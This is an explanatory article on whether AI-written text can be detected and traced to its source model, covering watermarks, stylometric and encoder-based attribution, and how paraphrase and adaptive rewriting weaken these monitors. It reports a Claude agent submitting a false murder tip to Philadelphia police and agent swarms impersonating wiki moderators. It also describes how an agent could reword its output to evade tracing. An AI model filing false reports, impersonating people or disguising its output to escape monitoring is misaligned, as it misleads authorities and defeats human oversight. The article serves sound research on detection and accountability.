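# Can a language model's output still be identified when the model tries to hide it?

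## What does it mean to identify a model's output, and how can a model hide it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to favour certain words, sentence shapes and layouts. These habits make up a model's fingerprint, the unintended regularities that distinguish its output from human writing and from the output of other models. Reading such fingerprints is a kind of stylometry, the measurement of writing habits to identify an author, which scholars applied to disputed letters and plays long before machines wrote prose. The subject has become more pressing as models work as agents, browsing the web, sending messages and filling in forms with little supervision, because outsiders may see only an agent's words. A model's style can also change. A change made on purpose to hide the source of a text while keeping its meaning is a disguise, and researchers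 call the practice authorship obfuscation.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia Police Department's website. Anthropic, the AI company that made the model, had set it to make up tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. In three sentences and fewer than forty words, the tip claimed that its author had seen someone matching the description near the street in question, and asked the police to get in touch. *Anthropic's AI filed a fake murder tip with Philadelphia police* (2026), from the security newsletter BagheeraAltered, reports that the name and contact fields were left blank. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam, that homicide investigators never saw it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October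 7. Anthropic had discovered it in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

The case would be harder if the agent reworded its draft before submitting the form so that no one could trace the tip. An investigator who pulled the message out of the spam folder would then have only the final wording.

### Three questions about a text

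A monitor is any person, organization or system that tries to identify the source of a text, such as the investigator, a police force, a platform, a model's provider or an automated system. The hider is the model, or the person using it, that changes the text to keep the monitor from identifying its source.

In detection, a monitor tries to determine whether a human or a machine wrote a text. The answer depends on what counts as machine-written. A witness with shaky English might ask a chatbot to tidy up a true account, so that the content comes from a person but the wording comes from a machine. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a test set for detectors that separates the origin of the content from the origin of the wording. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that detectors meant to catch any use of AI need a different evaluation from those meant to catch texts that are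 mostly AI's work.

Attribution means identifying which laboratory, model family or exact model wrote the text. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, point out that knowing a machine wrote a harmful text is often not enough, since investigators may have to trace it to a particular model or provider. Correct attribution in July would have led the Philadelphia police to Anthropic more than two months before Anthropic contacted them.

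The monitor may also want to know whether several texts share a source, whatever that source is. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a small German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but an agent's own claim about its identity is weak evidence, and these agents also impersonated the site's moderators. The investigators concluded that this swarm was probably distinct from the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July.

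### Watermarks, and why a monitor may have to do without them

Some providers make the monitor's work easier by adding a watermark, a signal that they plant in the text during generation and that a detector later reads with a key. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a fingerprint, which arises by itself and has no key, so the monitor can only judge how similar the text is to others. In the classic watermarking scheme, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, differently at each word, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose green words. A detector with the key then counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would occur by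 chance in only about one in a hundred million unmarked texts (z = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7). Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text refines this idea. Other schemes hide the signal in the random choices that the model makes anyway, so that, in theory, the statistics of the text do not change.

No fingerprint offers odds like these, but a watermark exists only if the provider chose to add one, as Ko and colleagues note. Many texts come from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. *OpenStamp* (2026) explains that users of these models control how the model picks its words, so they can bypass a step that adds a watermark. Developers can instead build the watermark into the weights, but it often does not survive routine changes to open models, such as compressing them, merging them or training them further.

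Rewriting is the other threat to a watermark, because many detectors check short runs of neighbouring words, and a single substitution can break a run. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off in which longer runs allow better prose but make the mark more fragile. Rewriting does not always remove the mark, however. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports tests of four watermarks for open models on text that an automatic paraphraser had reworded. Detection scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, depending on the watermark and the paraphraser's setting, on a scale (the AUROC, explained below) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a monitor finds no watermark, the text may be human, it may come from an unmarked model, or its mark may have been removed.

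### What the hider can do and know

Someone who wants to disguise a model's output can instruct the model to write in a style other than its own. They can also rewrite the finished text by hand, or with a paraphrasing model, machine translation or a commercial tool marketed to "humanize" AI prose. Or they can retrain the model so that new habits replace the old ones. Liu and colleagues include all of these among the attacks that an identification method should withstand.

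These methods differ in the access they require. Anyone who can use a chatbot can instruct it to disguise its writing, and anyone who has a text can rewrite it, but retraining a model requires access to its weights or to a provider's training service. An agent working alone can easily reword its own draft before sending it, but would need much more access to retrain itself.

Most attempts to hide a text's source are meant to keep the monitor from identifying it, which is called removal. Some may instead be meant to make the text look like the work of one chosen other author or model, which is called forgery. Liu and colleagues measure the two separately, because removal succeeds when the monitor rejects a true claim about the source, and forgery succeeds when it accepts a false one.

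How well these methods work depends on how much information the hider has about the detector. It may have none and rewrite without guidance. It may have only the general type, such as a detector that measures how predictable the wording is. Or it may have access to the detector's scores, so it can revise the text repeatedly and check the score each time. An adaptive disguise is one tuned with feedback from a detector or a stand-in for one. Perrone and Romano cite GradEscape, a rewriting tool that was tuned against detectors, or against imitations built from a detector's answers, and got text past commercial detectors.

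*OpenMarkX* includes a test in which the hider has that much access, and treats it as harsher than real deployment. That is fair for a detector that a provider keeps private, but too optimistic for a public one. Researchers have released the code of several leading detectors, and a hider can run those locally any number of times.

Nearly all the evidence on disguise comes from studies in which a person decides to disguise the text and uses the model as a tool. In the evasion studies that Perrone and Romano review, researchers swap words, prompt for a different style, paraphrase, translate or train a rewriter. Few experiments test a model that hides its style on its own initiative. The results therefore show what the techniques can do, but it is much less certain that a model would think of using them, or would carry them out as well as a research team with access to a detector.

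### What the monitor may hold

What the monitor has to work with varies just as much. It may have only one text, as the police did in July. It may have reference samples, which are texts known to come from each candidate model, and attribution by style is hardly possible without them. It may have many texts from one account. Or it may be the provider, with logs of what its models wrote. Perrone and Romano separate passive detectors, which use only the text, from watermarks and log searches, which need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Even logs help only when someone checks them, and Anthropic found its tip after 72 days.

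| The monitor holds | Hider knows nothing of the detector | Hider knows its general type | Hider sees its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text | Hider rewrites blind | Hider changes the features that this type measures | Hider revises until the text passes |
| Reference samples from candidate models | Hider cannot tell which of its habits count | Hider can aim for another candidate's habits | Hider can test a forgery before sending it |
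| Many texts from one account | Habits too faint to see in one text may add up | Hider must keep up the disguise in every text | Texts that pass singly may still fail as a group |
| The provider's logs | Monitor searches for the wording, and style matters little | Hider must do the rewriting where the provider keeps no log | Scores for style help little against a search of records |

### How to measure success

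A detector usually gives each text a score, and the monitor flags a text as machine-written if its score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that get flagged, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that get flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR is only informative alongside its FPR. A detector that flags every text has a TPR of 100%, but its FPR is also 100%.

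The usual remedy is to fix the FPR first. "TPR at 1% FPR" means that the tester sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags one human text in a hundred, then measures what share of machine texts it catches. The limit is strict because false accusations do harm; *Modeling the Attack* (2025) gives the example of a student falsely labeled a plagiarist because of a detector's error.

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look much better than they are.

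A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most machine texts when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose it scores 100 human texts and 100 machine texts. Of the human texts, 95 score below every machine text, but the other five, perhaps stiff official letters, score above 90 of the machine texts. The remaining ten machine texts score above everything else. The machine text scores higher in 9,550 of the 10,000 possible pairs of one machine and one human text (10 × 100 plus 90 × 95), so the AUROC is 0.955. But if the monitor allows only one false alarm, the threshold has to sit just under the highest-scoring letter, and the detector catches only ten of the 100 machine texts, a TPR of 10% at 1% FPR. With five false alarms allowed, it would catch them all.

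The AUROC misses this because it gives every threshold equal weight. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) objects that some of those thresholds flag far too many humans to be usable. Perrone and Romano found a gap between AUROC and the catch rate at a low FPR when they tested Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model. On text that models had written from scratch, it had an AUROC of 0.990 and caught 91.2% at 1% FPR. On human texts that the same models had rewritten, its AUROC was still 0.874, but it caught only 30.8% at 1% FPR.

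A detector can also have a good AUROC but a badly placed threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a detector that had an AUROC of 0.995 on an unfamiliar set of short texts but caught only 48% of the machine texts at its default threshold. Its scores separated human from machine texts almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Some sample texts of the new kind would be enough to correct it, whereas moving the threshold would not remove the overlap in the example of the letters.

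A detector's TPR also depends on which model wrote the text and what kind of text it is. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT, at 1% FPR, caught about 95% of undisguised stories by Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and 2% of undisguised news text by OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Any measure of how much a disguise reduces detection therefore has to start from the detector's TPR on undisguised text of the same kind from the same model.

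For the shared-source question, the same rates apply to pairs of texts, and a false positive is a pair by different authors that the monitor attributes to the same one. Attribution is measured by comparing accuracy with chance. Ko and colleagues tested which of five model families had written a text, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Their method was right 99.7% of the time when the topics and model versions were familiar from training, and 74.3% when both were new. That 74.3% is a strong result with five candidates but would be modest with two. Fast-DetectGPT was right 44% of the time on the same task under familiar conditions, so a good detector can be poor at attribution. Methods of this kind also always pick one of the five candidates, even when the text comes from a sixth model or a person.

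## What gives a model's writing away when nothing is hidden?

Chatbots given the same request may make the same points but write them differently. One puts spaces around its dashes, another mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and a third leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Many people do these things too, so a single habit proves little, and every identification method combines many small habits. The methods differ in which habits they measure and in how much text of known origin the monitor must collect first. The scores below are all for text that nobody tried to disguise.

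### Counting characters, words and punctuation

The least demanding method needs only reference samples and arithmetic. A program cuts every sample into overlapping runs of two to four characters, which capture commas, list markers and capital letters as well as words. It counts how often each run occurs, giving less weight to runs that appear in nearly every text. A simple classifier (logistic regression) then finds the weights for each candidate model that best separate its samples from the other candidates'. To attribute a new text, the program multiplies the text's counts by each candidate's weights, adds up the results and picks the candidate with the highest total.

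Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, trained a classifier to identify which of five systems had written an answer: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with web search, Gemini 3 Flash without it, Grok, or Perplexity's sonar-pro. The dataset contained 5,028 answers to everyday questions about gifts, companies and brands. On questions that were not in its training data, the classifier identified the right system 97.8% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always guessing the most common system. Żatuchin gave it only the first 800 characters of each answer because the collection software had cut off many of Gemini's answers mid-sentence, and a classifier given the full text could have recognized Gemini by the missing endings.

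The brands that a system recommended hardly mattered. The classifier's accuracy was 97.7% with brand names and all capitalized words masked, and 95.8% with only 24 statistics about formatting. But formatting is less reliable for a monitor than these results suggest, because it depends on the setting as well as the model. When Żatuchin trained the classifier only on answers given without web search, it recognized none of the 120 answers that Grok gave with web search on. A plain web form, which an agent might fill in, also has no room for headings or bold type.

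Wording and grammar leave traces that don't depend on layout. Żatuchin cites McGovern and colleagues, who found that simple classifiers could use counts of short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech to tell models apart in several kinds of text.

An even older technique, Burrows' Delta, comes from the study of disputed books and requires no training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, applied it to the 150 most common words plus 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. For each feature, they measured how many standard deviations a model's average lies from the average of all the texts. The distance between two models is the mean difference between these values across all the features. If one model uses "of" one standard deviation more than average and another uses it half a standard deviation less, they differ by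 1.5 on that feature. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own laboratory, in stories, news articles and opinion pieces alike.

### Encoders trained on samples

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of generating more text. A monitor can fine-tune, or further train, an encoder on texts of known origin until texts from the same source get similar embeddings. A final layer then converts each embedding into a score for each candidate source.

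In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), probably the best-known study of the subject, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder to identify which of five chat systems had written a text. According to Żatuchin's account, it was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. A simple classifier using counts of single words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Accuracy was still 88.9% when they shuffled the words of each text, and 73.1% when they kept only the formatting marks. Shuffling destroys the sentences and the argument but keeps the vocabulary, so most of what identifies a model must be which words it uses and how often.

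Other encoders, such as OTBDetector, attribute texts by distance. OTBDetector is trained by contrastive learning to place texts from the same source close together and texts from different sources far apart. It then assigns a new text to the source whose average embedding is nearest. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested it on news articles in 18 languages, written by seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, or by human journalists. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed texts and wrong attributions, was 0.90. The best method, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.93, while random guessing among the eight sources would score 0.125. The fingerprint is therefore also detectable in languages other than English, at least when the monitor has training samples in those languages.

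Encoders learn whatever separates the training texts, and some of those differences go out of date. Ko and colleagues measured this with MAABench, a collection of about 228,000 machine texts from five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). All five answered the same prompts in 90 to 220 words of continuous prose, without headings, lists or other markup, so a method tested on MAABench can't rely on layout as Żatuchin's could. The training texts were news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, written by one older version from each family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tests changed the kind of text, the model version, or both. The new kinds of text were patent abstracts and forum questions, with differently worded instructions, and the new versions were three later releases per family, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

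Four fine-tuned encoders, including one built on Sun and colleagues' design, scored above 99% in familiar conditions and about 95% on new kinds of text, but only 70% to 72% on new versions of the models. A laboratory changes its model's style with each release, so a detector soon becomes outdated unless whoever runs it collects fresh samples.

### A few samples and a general sense of style

The encoders on MAABench trained on about 30,000 texts per family, but an investigator may have only a handful of messages from an unknown agent. Style representations suit this situation because they are trained in advance on text by other writers.

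A developer trains the encoder on a large collection of writing by many human authors, with several texts from each, ideally on different topics. Training brings texts by the same author close together and keeps texts by different authors apart. If an author wrote once about gardening and once about football, the encoder can only match the two texts by style, so it learns to rely less on topic. Because the encoder learns to represent style in general, it can also place text by language models, even though its training included none.

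StyleDetect is a detector of this type. The monitor gives it a few texts known to be machine-written, and it computes the style representation of each. It does the same for the text in question and flags that text if its representation is close enough to the known ones, usually measured by the angle between the two lists of numbers (cosine similarity). The same comparison can attribute a text to one of several models, given a few samples from each, or test whether two anonymous texts share a source.

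The method's main weakness is noise. A short text contains few instances of any habit, so its position on the map is uncertain, and a handful of reference samples shows only roughly where a model's writing usually falls. The method also assumes that the features that distinguish human authors are the ones that distinguish models. That was reasonable, but it could fail for two models that differ only in ways that people seldom do.

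### How predictable the wording is

Some detectors need no samples. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. Its output therefore consists mostly of tokens to which language models give a high probability, while people more often choose low-probability tokens. A monitor can measure these probabilities with any open model.

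Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with what the measuring model would have written in its place. Suppose that the measuring model gives "the" a probability of 0.6, "a" 0.3 and "this" 0.1. If it drew the next word itself, the logarithm of the chosen word's probability would average −0.90. A text that has "the" at this point scores −0.51, which is above that average, and a text that has "this" scores −2.30, far below it. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by the standard deviation to be expected from chance:

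score = (sum of actual log-probabilities − sum of expected ones) / √(sum of their variances)

A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Correcting for what was expected matters because a writer has many good options in some sentences and only one in others.

Binoculars uses two related models. It measures how surprising the text is to one of them, on average per token, and divides this by how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at the same points. The division corrects for unusual subjects. A story about a capybara astronomer will be surprising whoever wrote it, but the two models' predictions will also differ more, so the ratio stays low if a machine wrote it.

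Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each reduce a text to one number, so they are badly suited to attribution. Ko and colleagues gave that number to a simple classifier, which in effect divides the scale into ranges and assigns each range to a model family. It therefore can't distinguish two families whose texts are equally predictable. Fast-DetectGPT reached 44% in familiar conditions, and Binoculars did hardly better. Sniffer, which compares measurements from four models, reached 76.0%, but it fell to 47.6% when the kind of text and the model version were both new.

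Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also did poorly at detection on MAABench. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 17.3% of the machine texts and Binoculars 26.1%, even in the conditions where the trained methods did best. By contrast, Fast-DetectGPT reached 91.2% on Perrone and Romano's texts. Ko and colleagues measured predictability with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The scores were probably low because this model does not predict the writing of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 very well. Detectors trained on MAABench's own texts caught nearly 100%, so the texts did contain a detectable signal, but predictability to an unrelated model was a poor measure of it.

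### One adapted model per family

ATLAS, Ko and colleagues' own method, also measures predictability, but it uses a separate version of the measuring model for each of the five families. Every version uses Qwen2.5-7B with its original weights unchanged, plus a small set of extra weights (an adapter). Training adjusts each adapter so that the model predicts that family's texts as well as possible. The five adapters together are 0.33% of the model's size.

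To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through all five settings and records the probability that each gives to every token. It then compares the settings one token at a time and limits how much any token can count. If it instead multiplied each setting's probabilities together and chose the family with the highest product, one unusual token, such as a rare name, could outweigh everything else.

For family *k* and token *t*, it divides the probability under *k*'s setting by the probability under each rival's setting. It lowers any ratio above one to exactly one, and then multiplies the ratios together:

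r(k, t) = [ product over all rivals j of min( p_k(t) / p_j(t), 1 ) ]^(1/T)

A family scores one on a token if it gives that token the highest probability of any family, and less than one otherwise. The exponent contains a "temperature" T, set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, so ATLAS computes the score, its square root, its fourth root and its eighth root. A family's final score, R(k), is the average of r(k, t) over all tokens and all four temperatures, and ATLAS picks the family with the highest R(k).

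Take an invented text of three tokens and only three candidate families. The settings give the tokens these probabilities:

| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
| Claude | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Gemini | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

By the plain product Claude wins, ten times ahead of GPT, though GPT's setting predicted two of the three tokens far better. Now clip the ratios. On the first token GPT's ratios are 0.5/0.05 = 10 and 0.5/0.025 = 20, and both drop to one, so its score is 1. On the second token Claude's ratios are 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 against GPT and 0.04/0.08 = 0.5 against Gemini, and its score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The rest follow in the same way:

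| Setting | Token 1 (T = 1) | Token 2 (T = 1) | Token 3 (T = 1) | Average at T = 1 | Final score, all four T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Claude | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Gemini | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

GPT wins. It lost all of the third token's score by doing very badly there, but it could not lose more than that. Higher temperatures restore some of the information that clipping discards. At T = 1, a bad score and a terrible one are both practically zero, but at T = 8 their eighth roots are clearly different. At T = 8 alone, Claude would be slightly ahead in this example, 0.81 to 0.75, so averaging over temperatures balances how many tokens a family wins against how badly it loses the others.

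The method paid off mainly where the encoders had struggled. The percentages are the share of texts attributed to the right one of five families:

| Method | Familiar conditions | New kinds of text | New model versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 44.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% | 31.9% |
| Binoculars | 45.6% | 46.5% | 36.1% | 32.6% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| Encoder after Sun and colleagues | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
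| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |

Clipping was an important part of the method. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 10,000 training texts per family, it raised accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8%. ATLAS also needed less data than the encoders. With 1,000 texts per family, it scored 80.1% on new versions, higher than any encoder trained on thirty times as many.

The errors behind the 74.3% average were uneven, however. When both the kind of text and the model version were new, ATLAS recognized more than 92% of Claude's texts, but it also attributed 52.5% of Gemini's and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. Each family had the same number of texts in the test, so even if ATLAS had recognized every Claude text, at most 57% of its "Claude" verdicts could have been right (100 out of 100 + 52.5 + 24.2). A monitor would therefore be unwise to accuse Anthropic based on one such verdict.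 A "Gemini" verdict would be much safer to rely on.

A model is even harder to identify when its writing is mixed with a person's. On another test set, OpenTuringBench, ATLAS chose among seven small open models and was right 99.8% of the time on ordinary news articles. When the models had revised and continued articles by people, it was right 41.9% of the time. That was still the best result of the ten methods tested, and guessing would be right 14% of the time. Nobody in the test was trying to hide anything, and accuracy fell because the articles mixed human wording with the model's.

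### Asking a frontier model who wrote it

In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning short story. The author was cleared of misconduct. The critics had a point at the time, since language models had a poor record as detectors, but Desai and colleagues found that the models have since improved. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right 94% of the time.

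The model gets one text and instructions to list its observations, with quotations, before judging who wrote it. It has no web access, reference samples or list of candidates.

Desai and colleagues tested detection on 36,427 documents from 24 existing test sets, comparing the models with Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector made by a company that employs one of the co-authors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3% of the texts that AI had written from its own ideas, and Pangram caught 96.7%. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. Both made too few errors to show which is better. Gemini also recognized 81.3% of the texts in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of that comparison because some of the edits had changed only about 2% of the words, and Pangram does not classify such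 lightly edited texts as AI writing.

Many of the documents had been public for years, so the models might have been trained on them. To check, Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates. Fable 5.2 agreed with Pangram on 97.6% of them. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only 78.2% of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI, and 0.5% of those Pangram labelled as human. Nobody knows for certain whether humans or AI wrote these articles, so the test measures agreement between detectors, not accuracy. But it makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the earlier scores.

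For attribution, 34 models from 11 laboratories wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts, 2,542 texts in all. Five models then named the source of each text:

| Model naming the source | Right laboratory: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Right laboratory: the other eight | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
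| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 misattributed only two of 973 texts from the three largest laboratories, even though it had no list to choose from. Both errors were on texts by Claude, so it wasn't merely recognizing its own relatives. Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. GPT-6.1 Sol, however, was among the best at detection but poor at attribution, because it named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of all texts.

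Naming the exact model was harder. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. This is probably because detectors learn a model's style from examples and discussion in their training data, which doesn't yet include any for a new model. Laboratories seem to keep a similar style across releases, which would explain why Opus 5.5 could name the right laboratory for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it.

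The observations the models listed give some idea of what a house style is. They described GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence and often using aphorisms. They described Claude as dryly witty, fair to opposing views and inclined to end quietly, and Gemini as piling up adjectives and stock phrases and inventing named sources and quotations in news articles. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon largely agreed on these descriptions. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the punctuation habits the models mentioned are easy to check by counting.

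Fable 5.2 recognized practically every Claude and GPT text, but it also attributed a great many texts from other laboratories to Anthropic and OpenAI. It was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI, compared with 79% when it named one of the smaller laboratories. These percentages depend on the mix of texts, and 21 of the 34 models came from the smaller laboratories. If most of the machine text on a platform came from ChatGPT and Claude, a verdict of "OpenAI" would be right much more often.

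The length of the texts is the other reason for caution. Half of the news articles in this test had more than 870 words, and the stories and opinion pieces were longer. Only 29 of the 973 texts from the big three had fewer than 500 words. Żatuchin's excerpts were 800 characters long, and MAABench's texts were at least about 90 words long. The tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police had fewer than forty words, and none of these studies shows that anyone could have attributed it by style.

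### Why one model gets mistaken for another

Many of the wrong answers follow a pattern. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. They did the same with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. Most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max were attributed to GPT.

Desai and colleagues suspect distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer may do this to acquire the teacher's coding or reasoning abilities, but the training makes the student imitate the text token by token, so it also picks up the teacher's use of commas, usual connectives and way of ending a paragraph. A method that measures these habits will then find them in the student's writing, even if nobody intended the resemblance.

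Ko and colleagues tested whether the habits carry over, using six open models whose makers say which model they learned from. They trained a version of ATLAS to choose among only GPT, Claude and Gemini. For every student, it picked the true teacher most often, for between 63% and 94% of the texts. Two students of GPT had started out as different models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta. ATLAS identified both as GPT, so it evidently detected the teacher's style rather than the original model's.

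For Kimi K3, there is evidence from outside the text. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory in which US security agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and a report by Anthropic that Moonshot was collecting Claude's outputs between May and July 2026. K3 came out that July. The change in style fits these dates. Fable 5.2 named Moonshot as the source of 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two previous releases, but none of K3's.

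Some of the errors probably happened because a detector faced with an unfamiliar model names a famous one instead. For most of the open-model texts they attributed to Claude, the detectors mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. The texts by K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, and all three detectors noted the same dry wit in them as in Claude's.

Burrows' Delta, which cannot default to famous names, supports this. Two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart. The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models and Qwen3.8 Max are 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, which is almost as close as two halves of the same model's texts. Earlier releases from the same laboratories were at least 0.27 away. Across all the models from outside the big three, the closer a model was to Claude relative to GPT, the more of its texts the detectors attributed to Claude (a rank correlation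 of 0.85). To test whether recent models are similar simply because they all write densely, Desai and colleagues removed the effect of six measures of density. K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model.

This evidence doesn't prove distillation in any particular case, and a forced choice among a few candidates can easily overstate a resemblance. ATLAS, offered only GPT, Claude and Gemini, attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. Fable 5.2, free to name any laboratory, correctly attributed most of K2.6's texts to Moonshot. K2.6's writing may resemble Claude's more than GPT's or Gemini's and still have a recognizable style of its own.

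Ko and colleagues added a way for ATLAS to reject all three candidates when none of the three settings predicts a text better than the original, unadapted model. This worked for two models with no reported link to the three families, rejecting 68% and 75% of their texts. But it rejected only 0.4% of the texts by DeepSeek-V3.2, even though ATLAS split the rest among GPT, Claude and Gemini with no clear winner.

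An investigator who finds a match with Claude's style can therefore conclude that the text came from Claude or from something that learned to write like it. In a case like the one in Philadelphia, that would justify asking Anthropic to search its logs. If Anthropic found nothing, the next suspects would include anyone who can download Kimi K3.

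## How much of the trace survives paraphrase, translation and instructions to disguise the style?

Researchers have tested blind disguises, which are made without feedback from a detector, mostly by having a second language model rewrite the text. These disguises weaken attribution much more than detection. How much they weaken attribution depends largely on whether the monitor's classifier was trained on disguised text.

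### Which habits fail first

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from one model in each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guessing would name the right model 12.5% of the time. They then altered the answers in several ways. One version lacks the first and last few words and all formatting, capital letters and punctuation. In another, a language model paraphrased the whole answer while keeping its meaning, tone, length and general layout. The harshest version is a paraphrase that they also stripped in the same way. A simple classifier (logistic regression) used four kinds of evidence, separately and together, and named the right model this often:

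| Evidence | Raw text | Stripped | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Counts of words and character runs | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding of the whole text | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Layout was the most fragile evidence. It beat guessing by 39.9 points on raw text (52.4 − 12.5) but by only 10.6 in the harshest version, a loss of about three-quarters. Word counts and grammar lost about two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. The paraphrase alone hardly affected layout, because the paraphraser kept the paragraphs and lists. A hider who changes only the wording therefore leaves the monitor clues that a few seconds of reformatting would have removed.

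Openings and endings also help identify the model. Cutting at most 15 words from each end of an answer, with no other changes, lowered the combined accuracy from 81.4% to 76.1%. The embedding was supposed to capture meaning, but it must also have captured a good deal of style, because its accuracy fell by 15 points on stripped text, whose meaning had hardly changed.

The classifier was still right more than half the time after a model had reworded every sentence, probably in part because a rewriter has to follow the text in front of it. Modarres and colleagues also tested how well a classifier trained on other prompts recognized the eight models at different tasks. It named the right model for 95.3% of answers that argued or gave advice, but for only 35.9% of passages that the models had rewritten and 39.4% of those they had put together from supplied notes. A model that rewrites a text thus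 leaves a fairly faint trace of its own, and much of the source's phrasing and order may remain. Results varied widely between models. The classifier recognized 75% of the rewrites by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 12.5% of those by GPT-4.1, which is no better than guessing.

A monitor who knows what the model was asked to do can identify it more accurately. The researchers had all eight models answer the same prompt, averaged the embeddings of the answers and subtracted this average from each embedding, which removes what the answers share because of the task. Accuracy on rewritten passages then rose to 48.8%. To use this method in an investigation, the monitor would have to guess the agent's instructions and give them to every candidate model.

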